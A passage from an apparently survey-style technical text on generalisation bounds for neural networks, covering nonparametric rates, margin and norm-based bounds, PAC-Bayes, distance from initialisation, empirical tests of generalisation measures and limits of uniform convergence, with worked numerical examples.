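| 20 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 590,000 | 0.59 |

The exponent d/(2β + d) is always below 1, so apart from constants and logarithms this rule never gives more parameters than examples. It also guarantees very little for problems with many inputs. A standard colour image for an ImageNet network has 150,528 numbers, so with 1.2 million images and β = 2, the formula gives an excess risk of 0.9996. If smoothness were the only regularity in photographs, 1.2 million of them would not be enough to learn to classify them.

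### Targets built from simpler functions

*Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2017) considers targets composed of functions that each have few inputs. For example, four functions might combine eight inputs in pairs, two more combine those four results in pairs, and a last one combines the remaining two. If each of the seven functions has smoothness 2, the relevant number of inputs is two instead of eight.

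With a million examples, and again leaving out constants and logarithms, treating the target as a general smooth function of eight inputs leads to 10,000 parameters and an excess risk of 0.01, while using the pairwise structure leads to 100 non-zero weights and an excess risk of 0.0001. Schmidt-Hieber proved that sparse ReLU networks achieve the best possible rate for such targets, up to logarithmic factors, with a depth that grows with the logarithm of the number of examples. The analyst does not have to specify which inputs belong together. Wavelet methods, which combine a fixed set of localised waves, cannot match this rate.

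Only the non-zero weights count towards the estimation error in this theory. The network may have more potential connections than training examples, provided nearly all the weights are zero. The theorem also assumes that the problem has a precise form of hierarchical structure. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that many problems in vision, language and speech are hierarchical, which makes the assumption plausible for them, but nobody has established that photographs have the precise structure the theorem needs.

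### A sharper count

Logarithmic factors can make a good exponent useless in practice. The best earlier rate for learning targets of bounded slope with deep networks included a factor of log⁶ n, which is about 7 million when n, the number of examples, is a million. Ou and Bölcskei (2024) removed this factor in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation* and so reached the optimal rate.

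They replaced VC dimension with the covering number, the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of one of them. The upper bound comes from rounding the weights. In a network of width w and depth L whose weights are at most 1 in size, changing every weight by at most 2^(−b) changes the output by at most L(w + 1)^L 2^(−b). For width 100, depth 10 and ε = 0.01, rounding to 77 binary places is therefore precise enough, and counting the rounded networks bounds the covering number. Its logarithm is of order

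w²L × [L log(w + 1) + log(1/ε)]

Ou and Bölcskei's main contribution was a matching lower bound, for widths and depths of at least 60, so no other covering of the class can improve the order of this expression. When ε is not extremely small, the expression amounts to the number of parameters times the depth times a logarithm, much like the VC dimension. Bounding each weight separately, with a bound of 1 or more, therefore doesn't make the class dramatically smaller.

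### Can training reach these rates?

All the rates so far concern f₂, the function with the lowest training error in the class, not the network that gradient descent returns. The theories of the three errors are hard to combine because their assumptions differ. Approximation theorems use weights chosen by hand. Proofs that gradient descent succeeds usually need more weights than examples, while classical estimation bounds need fewer.

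Welper (2024), in *Approximation and Gradient Descent Training with Neural Networks*, analysed approximation and optimisation together, assuming unlimited data. In his simplest case, the network has one input and one hidden layer, and training changes only the biases, the constants added inside its units. For the smoothest targets the theorem allows, the proved bound on the squared error falls roughly as width to the power −1/12, so halving it takes about 4,000 times the width. With freely chosen weights, four times the width would be enough. Experiments showed a rate between the two, so the gap comes partly from the proof and partly from the training.

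Welper and Keene (2025), in *Approximation, Estimation and Optimization Errors for a Deep Neural Network*, bounded all three errors at once for deep, fully connected networks with inputs on the unit sphere, where training changes only the second-to-last layer. Their result for ordinary least squares covers networks with fewer weights than examples. A second result, which uses a loss function based on a kernel (a measure of similarity between inputs), also covers overparameterised networks.

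Jiao and colleagues review another approach, which compares the trained network with a hand-built approximation of the target instead of with f₂. It gives a complete guarantee for many small networks running in parallel, trained by a form of gradient descent that moves the weights back into a permitted region after each step. Kohler (2025), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression*, proved a nearly optimal rate for smooth targets when gradient descent learns every weight of an overparameterised network. These results show that a parameter count below n, though sufficient for a good rate in the classical theory, is not necessary.

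### The assumptions that practice breaks

Ordinary training does not search for sparse networks. Schmidt-Hieber's estimator has the lowest training error among all networks with a given number of non-zero weights, wherever those weights are. There are more than 10^241 ways to place 100 non-zero weights in 10,000 positions. Gradient descent leaves almost all weights non-zero and does not bound their sizes in advance unless a constraint is added.

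Exact minimisation of the training error is no easier to achieve. To keep an excess risk of 0.001, training must get to within about 0.001 of the lowest training error in the class. In a network with fewer parameters than examples, that minimum is generally unknown, so nobody can check whether training has come close to it. In a large enough network the minimum is zero, which makes the check easy, but the parameter count then no longer gives a useful bound.

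The best size also depends on β. With four inputs and a million examples, someone who assumes β = 2 will choose about 1,000 parameters. If β is really 1, the best number is about 10,000, and the smaller network has roughly three times the excess risk. Comparing several sizes on held-out examples avoids having to guess β, but it doesn't use the VC count. Developers of large language models likewise choose sizes from curves fitted to the measured losses of smaller models, without assuming a value of β for text.

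## Bounds based on weight norms and margins

A linear classifier labels an input x by the sign of the score w·x. If x has a million coordinates, the classifier's VC dimension is a million, so 50,000 examples are far too few for the VC bound to be useful. The classifier's margin on an example is the amount by which the score favours the correct label, which here is the label (+1 or −1) times the score. If the weight vector w and every input have length at most 1, and the margin is at least 0.1 on every training example, a different count applies, which is 100 however many coordinates the inputs have.

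### From a million to a hundred

The new count is the largest number of points that these classifiers can label in every possible way with a margin of 0.1. If they can do this for m points xᵢ, then for every choice of signs εᵢ, some w satisfies εᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 0.1 at each point. Adding these inequalities gives w·Σεᵢxᵢ ≥ 0.1m. Since w has length at most 1, Σεᵢxᵢ must have length at least 0.1m.

If a fair coin toss decides each sign εᵢ, the cross-terms in the squared length of Σεᵢxᵢ average to zero, so the mean squared length is at most m. Some choice of signs therefore gives a length of at most √m. Since the length is also at least 0.1m for every choice of signs, 0.1m ≤ √m, and m is at most 100. For weights of length M, inputs of length B and margin γ, the same argument gives m ≤ (MB/γ)².

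A hundred unit vectors reach this limit, because a weight vector with entries of ±0.1 can label them in any way and has length 1. The classifier can also label all million unit vectors in any way, but only if each weight shrinks to ±0.001, which shrinks the margin too. VC dimension includes those labellings regardless of their margin. With 50,000 examples, √(d/n) is 4.5 if d is a million and 0.045 if d is a hundred.

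Bartlett (1998) made the corresponding argument for networks in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*. The paper showed that if training finds a network with small weights and a small squared error on the training examples, its performance on new data depends on the size of the weights rather than their number.

The conference version, Bartlett (1996), covers networks with L layers of sigmoid units in which the absolute values of each unit's weights sum to at most A. The probability of a mistake exceeds an estimate based on the training error by at most order (cA)^(L(L+1)/2)/√n, for some constant c and ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound does not depend on the width of the layers, but it can grow quickly with depth. The exponent is 3 for two layers and 55 for ten, so if cA is 2, the factor is 8 for two layers and about 4 × 10^16 for ten.

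### Rademacher complexity and the basic margin bound

Rademacher complexity extends the coin-toss argument to any class of functions with numerical outputs. Toss a coin for each training input to get signs εᵢ, find the function in the class F that matches them best, and average over the tosses:

Rad(F) = E[max over f in F of (1/n) Σ εᵢf(xᵢ)]

A class with one function has zero complexity. For linear functions, the best w points in the direction of Σεᵢxᵢ, so the complexity equals M/n times the average length of that vector and is at most MB/√n.

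Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved general risk bounds in terms of this quantity. The margin bound takes three steps:

1. Symmetrise. As in the proof of the VC bound, compare the training sample with a ghost sample. Swapping a training example with its ghost partner leaves the probabilities unchanged, so each difference between their losses can be multiplied by a random sign. Separating the two samples again shows that the largest excess of risk over training error is, on average, at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses.
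2. Replace the 0/1 loss with a ramp. The 0/1 loss jumps when the margin crosses zero, so it ignores how large the margin is. The ramp loss is 1 for margins of zero or less, falls in a straight line to 0 at margin γ, and stays there. It is never below the 0/1 loss, so a bound on the ramp loss also bounds the error rate.
3. Apply contraction. If a function with slope at most s is applied to every output of a class, the Rademacher complexity grows by a factor of at most s. The ramp has slope 1/γ, so the complexity of the losses is at most Rad(F)/γ.

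With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class then satisfies

R(f) ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + (2/γ) Rad(F) + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

For the classifier with a million inputs, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the first term is zero, the second is 0.089 and the third is 0.018. The bound therefore guarantees an error rate of at most 10.8%, even though the classifier has twenty times as many parameters as examples.

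The bound requires γ to be fixed in advance, but a union bound over a grid of values removes this restriction and adds only a small logarithmic term. A larger γ reduces the second term of the bound and usually raises the first, because more training examples have margins below γ.

### Peeling off the layers

Applying the margin bound to a network requires the Rademacher complexity of the class of networks. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) bounds this complexity by removing one layer at a time. The network is W_L σ(W_{L−1} … σ(W₁x)), where σ is the ReLU and the Wⱼ are weight matrices. Mⱼ is a limit on the Frobenius norm of Wⱼ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

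The last layer multiplies the signed sum of its inputs by at most M_L. What remains is the length of a signed sum of ReLU outputs. Contraction removes the ReLU, whose slope is at most 1, but costs a factor of 2 here because a length can be large when the signed sum is large in either direction. The same step then removes the next layer, and so on down to the inputs, where the signed sum has an average length of at most B√n. The result is

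Rad(F) ≤ 2^(L−1) × M₁M₂…M_L × B/√n

The width of the layers doesn't appear in the bound. A layer with a limited Frobenius norm can match random signs best by giving all its weight to one unit, so extra units don't help. They can help under other norms, such as one that limits the length of each unit's incoming weights separately. If 100 copies replace a unit and the next layer averages them using weights of 1/100, the network computes the same function, but the averaging unit's weights have length 1/10. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro proved that with enough copies, networks under such a limit can fit any labelling of any number of points, however small the limit.

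Depth is still a problem. Even if every Mⱼ is 1, ten layers contribute a factor of 512, which would raise the second term of the margin bound in the example above from 0.089 to about 46.

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, reduced the factor 2^L to about √L. They apply an exponential function to the signed sum before peeling and take the logarithm at the end:

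n Rad(F) ≤ (1/λ) log E[max over f of exp(λ Σ εᵢf(xᵢ))]

Each layer still contributes a factor of 2, but this factor is now inside the logarithm, so L layers add only L log 2. This term is divided by λ, so it shrinks as λ grows, while the rest of the bound increases. Choosing λ to minimise the bound gives a factor of √(2L log 2) + 1, which is 4.7 for ten layers.

### Spectral norms

The product of Frobenius norms can be very large even when no layer amplifies its input. The 100 × 100 identity matrix leaves every input unchanged but has a Frobenius norm of 10, so the product for ten such layers is 10 billion. Its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, is 1.

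Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound in which only the spectral norms multiply. Write ‖Wⱼ‖ for the spectral norm of layer j, S for the product of all L spectral norms, and aⱼ for the sum of the lengths of the incoming weight vectors of the units in layer j. Up to constants and logarithms, the risk exceeds the share of training examples with margin below γ by at most

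(B/(γ√n)) × S × (Σ (aⱼ/‖Wⱼ‖)^(2/3))^(3/2)

The proof uses covering numbers. It replaces each weight matrix with the nearest one from a finite list and tracks the resulting error through the network. Later layers can amplify an error by at most the product of their spectral norms, and the ReLU cannot amplify it, which is why S appears in the bound. The errors from different layers add up, so the other norms appear in a sum.

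Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, proved a similar bound more simply. They add random noise to the trained weights and apply a PAC-Bayes theorem, which includes a larger penalty for models that were less likely under a distribution fixed before seeing the data. The penalty is smaller when more noise can be added to the weights without changing any output by more than γ/4.

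Their main lemma bounds how much noise in the weights can change the network's output. If the spectral norm of the noise in each layer is at most 1/L of the layer's own, the output changes by at most eBS times the sum over layers of the ratio of these two norms. The constant e appears because (1 + 1/L)^L is below e for every L. For example, with ten layers and 1% noise in each, the output changes by at most 27% of BS.

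The bounds are easiest to compare in a single example. Suppose a network has ten layers of width h = 100, and each weight matrix has a spectral norm of 1, a Frobenius norm of 5, and incoming weight vectors of equal length. Every bound is B/(γ√n) times a factor, where F is the product of the Frobenius norms:

| Method | Factor, without constants and logarithms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Peeling | 2^(L−1) F | 5 billion |
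| Peeling inside a logarithm | √L F | 31 million |
| Covering numbers | S (Σ (aⱼ/‖Wⱼ‖)^(2/3))^(3/2) | 1,581 |
| PAC-Bayes | S L √(h Σ ‖Wⱼ‖²_F/‖Wⱼ‖²) | 1,581 |

The last two agree because all units have incoming weight vectors of the same length and all layers have the same norms. In general, the PAC-Bayes bound is never better than the final version of the covering bound, as both papers note.

The VC bound √(d/n) for the same network, which has about 100,000 parameters and ten layers, is about 1,000/√n. This is smaller than any of the norm bounds unless γ is larger than B. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro calculated that, even if BS/γ is as low as 1, their bound can be smaller than the VC bound only when the squared ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm is well below h/L. This squared ratio is roughly the number of directions in which a layer acts strongly. In the example it is 25, and h/L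 is 10. For a large square matrix of independent random weights it is about h/4, so in a network with more than four layers, the norm bound can improve on the VC bound only if the layers act strongly in fewer directions than random ones would.

### Why margins must be normalised

Doubling every weight in the example would raise each spectral norm to 2. The product S would then be 2^10 = 1,024, and every bound in the table would be 1,024 times as large for the same margin γ. Since the bounds shrink as 1/√n, offsetting this increase would take about a million times as many examples.

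Doubling all ten weight matrices in a ReLU network without bias terms multiplies its outputs by 1,024 but leaves its predictions unchanged. The margins grow by the same factor, so the bound does not change either. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) points out that the scale of the outputs does not affect 0/1 loss, whereas a norm is meaningful only relative to that scale. Neither the weights nor the margins are informative alone, so the quantity to compare between networks is the margin divided by the norms.

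The normalised margin also gives a lower bound on how far an input must move before the network's prediction changes. Moving an input by a distance r changes each score by at most Sr, and the difference between two scores by at most 2Sr, so the prediction cannot change until the input has moved at least γ/(2S). Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky added random noise to CIFAR-10 images and found that the noise changed the labels of 5.86% of the 100 images with the lowest margins, compared with 0.04% of high-margin images.

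They also compared AlexNet networks trained on true and random CIFAR-10 labels. The raw margins had similar distributions, but after division by the norms in the bound, the margins were clearly smaller for random labels. A norm-based bound can therefore be larger for random labels than for true ones, which Zhang and colleagues' experiments showed to be impossible for any bound that depends only on the function class.

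If each of a network's ten layers has a spectral norm of 2 because of training rather than rescaling, its margins need not be 1,024 times as large, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. For instance, if the first layer doubles one coordinate and halves another, and the second layer does the reverse, the two together leave every non-negative input unchanged, but their spectral norms multiply to 4. With ten such layers, the bound would contain a factor of 1,024 even though the network stretches no input.

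A bound for the whole class cannot avoid this factor. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved that if one limits only the product of the spectral norms, the Rademacher complexity of the class is at least proportional to that limit, because some networks in the class stretch their inputs by that much. The theorem also does not explain why training would find networks with large normalised margins.

### Removing the dependence on size

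Even when S is fixed, the covering bound grows with depth. Each aⱼ is at least as large as the spectral norm, so the last factor is at least L^(3/2), or about 32 for ten layers. Golowich and colleagues argue that this growth is not always necessary. In a network with one unit per layer, the first layer has a weight vector w₁ and each later layer has a single weight. If the later weights are positive, they only rescale the output, so the network computes the same functions as a single ReLU unit. Its complexity should therefore be MB/√n at any depth, where M bounds the product of the norms.

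They turned this idea into a bound for general networks. The ratio of a matrix's Frobenius norm to its spectral norm is at least 1, and is close to 1 only if the matrix acts almost entirely in one direction. If the product of these ratios is limited and the network is very deep, some early layer must have a ratio close to 1. That layer passes on little more than a single number, so the rest of the network can be replaced by a function of one variable, however many layers it has. The resulting bound on the complexity is of order

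BR √(log(R/Γ)/√n)

where R is an upper limit on the product of Frobenius norms and Γ a lower limit on the product of spectral norms.

This expression contains neither depth nor width, but it falls only as n^(−1/4). In the earlier example with 50,000 training examples, if R stayed the same, it would be smaller than the bound with √L only for networks of more than about 3,600 layers. But each added layer with a Frobenius norm of 5 multiplies R by 5. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is restrictive, and that even norms of 2 per layer make the bound grow as 2^L. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) keeps the faster rate of the √L bound but replaces the L under the square root with a sum of L terms, each at most 1. This sum can stay small in a deep network if the terms fall quickly.

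Golowich and colleagues also proved that spectral norms alone cannot give a bound independent of network size, because the complexity of the class can grow as the square root of the width. Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, found that a Frobenius limit on the first layer is enough if the other layers have limited spectral norms. However, the result they build on requires a number of examples of order 2^(M²/ε²), up to logarithms in the exponent, to reach accuracy ε with weights of norm M. They proved that this exponential growth is unavoidable for the class they study. If M is 1 and ε is 0.1, the exponent alone is 100, which was the whole complexity of the linear classifier.

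### Distance from initialisation

Training starts from random weights, which contain no information about the data but can account for most of a wide network's norm. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output, the path norm is the sum of |vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖ over the hidden units, where wⱼ is the vector of incoming weights of hidden unit j and vⱼ is its outgoing weight. It suits ReLU networks because multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten changes neither the function nor the path norm.

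The common form of Kaiming initialisation draws each weight with variance 2/k, where k is the number of inputs to the unit. With m hidden units, the path norm then starts at about 1.6√m, which is 13 for 64 units and 817 for 262,144. A bound based on the path norm therefore gets looser with width even if training hardly changes the weights.

A bound can measure how far training moves the weights from their starting values, rather than how large they are, because the starting values are fixed before the network sees any data. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's theorem already allows this, because one may subtract any fixed reference matrix from each Wⱼ before computing aⱼ. But the bound still includes the product of the spectral norms of the full matrices Wⱼ, and aⱼ can exceed the Frobenius norm by a factor of √m. Magen and Shamir removed the dependence on width for networks with one hidden layer,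 but only for smooth activations, which excludes the ReLU.

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, combined the path norm with distance from initialisation. Let wⱼ⁰ be the starting weights of hidden unit j, and define

κ = Σ |vⱼ| ‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖

For inputs of length 1 and a single output, their bound on the generalisation gap is, up to constants and logarithms,

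(‖v‖/n) √(Σ σ(wⱼ⁰·xᵢ)²) + κ/√n

where the sum under the root runs over all hidden units and training inputs. The first term is the cost of choosing output weights for a hidden layer that stays at its starting values. The second is the cost of moving the hidden layer.

The path norm κ can be much smaller than the product of Frobenius norms that earlier bounds used, and with one output it is never larger. Suppose 10,000 hidden units each have an outgoing weight of 0.01, and training moves only one of them, by a distance of 1. Then κ is 0.01, while the product, ‖v‖ times the Frobenius distance the hidden weights move, is 1. If all the units move equally far and the Frobenius distance is still 1, both are 1.

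The usual peeling argument fails here because it relies on rescaling each unit's weights, and a fixed starting point rules that out. Lei and Xie instead divide the change in each unit's output by the distance its weights have moved. They group the possible distances into ranges that double in size, so that within each range the distance, and therefore the ratio, is known to within a factor of 2. A union bound over all units and ranges then adds only a logarithmic dependence on the width.

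They also proved a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity for networks in which the hidden weights move by at most R_W in total and ‖v‖ is at most R_V. Let r₀ be the length of the shortest starting weight vector. The complexity is then at least of order (R_W − r₀)R_V/√n, plus a term that matches the first term of the upper bound. The proof assigns all of the allowed movement to a single unit and switches off the others. When R_W is well above r₀, the upper and lower bounds agree up to a logarithmic factor. This agreement holds for the class as a whole, where κ can be as large as R_W R_V, so it does not show that the upper bound is tight for a trained network with a much smaller κ.

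### How small the path-norm bound is in practice

Lei and Xie evaluated the full bound, including all its constants, on two binary classification tasks. One was distinguishing the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST (13,007 training images), and the other was distinguishing aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 (10,000 training images). They trained two-layer ReLU networks with 64 to 262,144 hidden units on MNIST, and with up to 131,072 on CIFAR-10. The widest network had about 268 million parameters, more than 20,000 per training image.

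Their bound stayed below 1 at every width on both tasks. None of the other bounds they computed did, including the VC bound, the spectral bounds and the bound based on the ordinary path norm. The path norm measured from initialisation hardly changed with width.

A bound between ½ and 1 does not guarantee that a network does better than chance on these tasks, because guessing between two equally common classes is wrong half the time. The loss is a ramp with γ = 1, and its average over the training examples has to be added to the bound on the gap. The formula adds 1 to κ before multiplying by the constants, so with δ = 0.05 the bound on the gap is at least 12 percentage points for the digits and 14 for the photographs, even if training leaves the hidden layer unchanged.

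The first term may also depend more on width than Lei and Xie suggest. They write that it does not grow with the number of hidden units under Kaiming initialisation. This is true if the starting weights have variance 2/m, but in the common form the variance is 2 divided by the number of inputs, and the term grows as √m. The growth is slow for images with 1,024 inputs. In the widest digit network, the term would be about 0.14 times ‖v‖ before constants.

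The training procedure helped to keep κ small, because Lei and Xie stopped as soon as the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes through the digits or 50 through the photographs. Networks trained until they fit every example would probably move further from their starting weights. Biggs and Guedj (2022), in *Non-Vacuous Generalisation Bounds for Shallow Neural Networks*, had already obtained non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for similar networks, with one hidden layer and smooth activations, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images.

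Lei and Xie leave deeper networks and convolutional networks as open problems. With a single hidden layer, a change in the hidden weights reaches the output through one set of output weights, and κ measures its effect directly. In a deeper network, each later layer can amplify the change, and the known bounds account for this with a product of norms.

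## How well norm-based and data-dependent bounds predict test error

The VC bound for the CIFAR-10 ResNets was vacuous and also ranked the networks in the wrong order. A bound can have either fault without the other. Multiplying a bound by a million makes it useless as a limit on error but doesn't change the ranking. A valid bound of 40% for every network would be informative about each one but wouldn't help in choosing between them. Most bounds on deep networks are vacuous, so large experiments have concentrated on whether the bounds rank networks correctly.

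### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues made the first large comparison in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks and calculated more than 40 measures, some taken from bounds and some from earlier experiments. Their main analysis used 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They trained each network until its cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01, so that differences in training loss would not account for differences in the generalisation gap.

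They scored each measure by Kendall's τ, which is an average over all pairs of networks. A pair counts as 1 if the measure and the generalisation gap rank it in the same order, and −1 if they rank it in opposite orders. Perfect agreement gives a τ of 1, guessing gives 0, and a reversed ranking gives −1. A τ of 0.5 means that 75% of the pairs are in the right order.

A high τ can be misleading. In this collection, a measure that captured depth perfectly but ranked networks of equal depth at random would have a τ of 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated Ψ, which compares only networks that differ in a single setting and then averages over the seven settings. The depth-only measure has a Ψ of 0.11.

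| Measure | τ | Ψ | When only depth changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC bound | −0.251 | −0.154 | −0.909 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 |
| Frobenius distance from initialisation | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.330 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 |
| Sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 |
| True gap plus noise of 0.02 | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.717 |

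The spectral bound ordered about 77% of the pairs wrongly, and its correlation with the gap was negative for each of the seven settings. Its ranking was still informative, mostly about depth, but it was reversed, because deeper networks had smaller gaps and larger products of norms.

Distance from initialisation was also a poor predictor of the generalisation gap, although several theories suggest that networks closer to their starting weights should generalise better. Its correlation with the gap was −0.833 when only dropout changed. More dropout usually reduced the gap, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that it may also have increased the norms.

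Path norm had a positive correlation for all seven settings. The best measure in the table was sharpness, which is high if a small change to the weights, relative to their size, can raise the training error above 10%. Sharpness is related to the PAC-Bayes bounds, which also depend on how much noise the weights can tolerate.

Averages over many comparisons can hide consistent failures, so Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues looked for the worst case in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020). They trained networks with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, training-set size and data set (CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers), using ten random seeds for each. They dropped 300 of the 10,000 runs because the networks had not fitted the training data well enough.

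Each comparison took two combinations that differed in one respect, such as a depth of 2 or 3, and paired all ten runs of one with all ten runs of the other. The sign-error is the share of these pairs for which a measure predicts the wrong direction of change in the gap. Dziugaite and colleagues left out pairs whose gaps were too close for the test set to distinguish. Across 1.6 million rankings, each of the 24 measures had a sign-error of 100% in at least one comparison.

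This is a severe standard, because one bad comparison gives a measure the worst possible score however well it does elsewhere. Dziugaite and colleagues defend it by arguing that a theory should hold throughout the range it is supposed to explain. They also broke the results down by setting. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, and norm-based measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed. When depth changed, most measures predicted the effect wrongly in most comparisons. The effect of width was hard to assess because width barely affected the generalisation gap in these overparameterised networks, and only 328 of the 4,000 width comparisons remained after the noise filter.

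### Changing the optimiser without changing the test error

Path norm did well on average in both studies, but researchers have since found that it depends heavily on training details. In *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on Fashion-MNIST with different optimisers and learning rates. Test error was nearly the same for the three versions below, but path norm differed by a factor of about a million.

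| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm | As training data increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.01 | starts near 10⁵ | falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | near 0.1 | no steady trend |
| Adam | 0.001 | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | falls by a factor of about 10,000 |

Dividing the path norm by the margin did not remove the problem. The path norm also kept changing after the networks had fitted every training example. With momentum, the network fitted them all after about 27 passes through the data, and the norm then slowly declined. With Adam at the same learning rate, this took about 114 passes, and the norm kept rising.

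Part of the explanation is that many modern networks contain normalisation layers, which cancel the overall scale of the weights before them. Zhang and Louis proved that, for networks whose output does not depend on this scale, training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay is equivalent to training with an exponentially growing learning rate and a suitable varying decay. The two resulting networks compute the same function at every step, but the weights in one can be larger by any factor. A measure based on the raw size of the weights can therefore be made arbitrarily large without changing the test error.

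Zhang and Louis accept that a good measure should respond to the choice of optimiser, because the optimiser influences which function a network learns. They object only to large changes in a measure when the test error stays almost the same. A stable measure can still predict test error poorly. Parameter counts were almost perfectly stable in their experiments, yet they ranked Jiang and colleagues' networks worse than guessing would have.

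Some PAC-Bayes measures were less sensitive to the optimiser but also insensitive to the data. One of them, based on the distance of the weights from zero, gave nearly the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is much harder than the other two.

A bound based on functions instead of weights did better here. It depends on the probability that a network with random weights produces the training labels. This probability is minute, but the bound can still be small because it uses the probability's logarithm divided by the number of examples. Labels with a simple pattern are far more probable than random ones, so the bound is smaller for them. On two-class versions of the three data sets, the bound was non-vacuous, was higher for harder data sets, and rose smoothly with the share of corrupted labels.

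The calculation approximates the network as a Gaussian process, which is most accurate for very wide networks. Its result is the same for every optimiser, so it cannot explain why one training method works better than another. It also bounds the error of a function drawn at random from those that fit the data, which may differ from the function that training finds.

### When more data makes a bound worse

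A bound of the form √(C/n) shrinks with more data only if C grows more slowly than n. C is fixed in a VC-dimension bound, but in a norm-based bound it depends on the trained weights, which can move further during training when there are more examples to fit. If the product of the weight norms, which enters C squared, grows in proportion to n, the bound grows as √n.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that some of the best bounds of the time increased as the training set grew, while the actual generalisation gap shrank. Dziugaite and colleagues found the same for products of Frobenius norms, mainly in shallow, narrow networks.

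A better norm might fix this, but Nagarajan and Kolter also argued that the problem can lie in uniform convergence itself. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), concludes that in some overparameterised settings every uniform-convergence bound is vacuous. A simplified form of Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example shows how this can happen.

Suppose a training set has n = 1,000 examples, with labels y that are +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one signal coordinate, equal to 2y/√n, and D = 1,000,000 noise coordinates. The noise coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 32/D, so the noise vector has a squared length of about 32. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step, which sets its weight vector to Σ yᵢxᵢ.

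The signal weight is then 2√n, so the signal adds 2√n × 2/√n = 4 to the margin of any example. What the noise adds depends on the example:

- **New example.** Its noise is unrelated to the noise in the weights, so the contribution has mean zero and standard deviation 32√(n/D), or about 1. A mistake requires a deviation of about four standard deviations, and the risk is about 0.004%.
- **Training example.** The weights include this example's own noise vector, which adds about 32. The margin is about 36, and the classifier gets every training example right.
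- **Training example with its noise reversed.** Multiplying the noise coordinates by −1 changes the contribution to −32. The margin is about −28, and the classifier gets every one of these examples wrong.

Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed training set S′ was as likely as S. The most favourable form of uniform convergence sets aside unusual samples with total probability δ and includes in the class only the classifiers that training returns on the remaining samples. If δ is well below ½, both S and S′ must remain for some sample S. The classifier trained on S is then in the class and has almost no risk, but its error on S′ is 100%. Any uniform bound on |R(f) − Rₙ(f)| must therefore be at least 0.9999.

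Choosing another norm cannot help, because the class already contains only the functions that training typically returns. The classifier generalises almost perfectly, but there is always an equally likely sample on which it would fail completely.

### Two ways around the example

The classifier does far better on new data than on S′, so the discrepancy is in the harmless direction. A guarantee about risk only needs an upper bound on R(f) − Rₙ(f), not on its absolute value. This difference can never exceed the risk, which in the example is tiny for every classifier that training typically returns. But using that fact to prove a bound would be circular, because the bound is meant to show that the risk is small.

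Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2020), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, instead apply uniform convergence to a surrogate model g that resembles the trained model f but is easier to analyse. The risk of f splits into parts:

R(f) = Rₙ(g) + [R(g) − Rₙ(g)] + [R(f) − R(g)]

In the linear example, let g keep the signal weight and set all the noise weights to zero. The signal weight is 2√n for every sample, so g is a single fixed function and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between its training and test error. g makes no training errors. The last bracket is at most the share of new inputs on which f and g disagree, which is about 0.004%. The argument therefore gives a good bound for f, even though applying uniform convergence directly to f does not.

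The difficulty is finding g. In this example we know which coordinates are noise because it was built that way, but no comparable separation is known for a network trained on photographs.

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that a bound computed only from the training sample and the trained function cannot be uniformly tight in overparameterised settings. Suppose that a class can label a very large set of inputs in every possible way and that coin tosses fix the true labels. One learner happens to return the true labelling, so its risk is zero. Another copies the training labels and tosses new coins for all other inputs, so its risk is almost ½. Someone who sees only the sample and the returned function cannot tell the two learners apart, because each returns a random labelling that agrees with the sample. A valid bound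 must therefore be almost ½ for both. A tighter bound requires some information about the distribution or the training method.

### Counting the directions that learned features occupy

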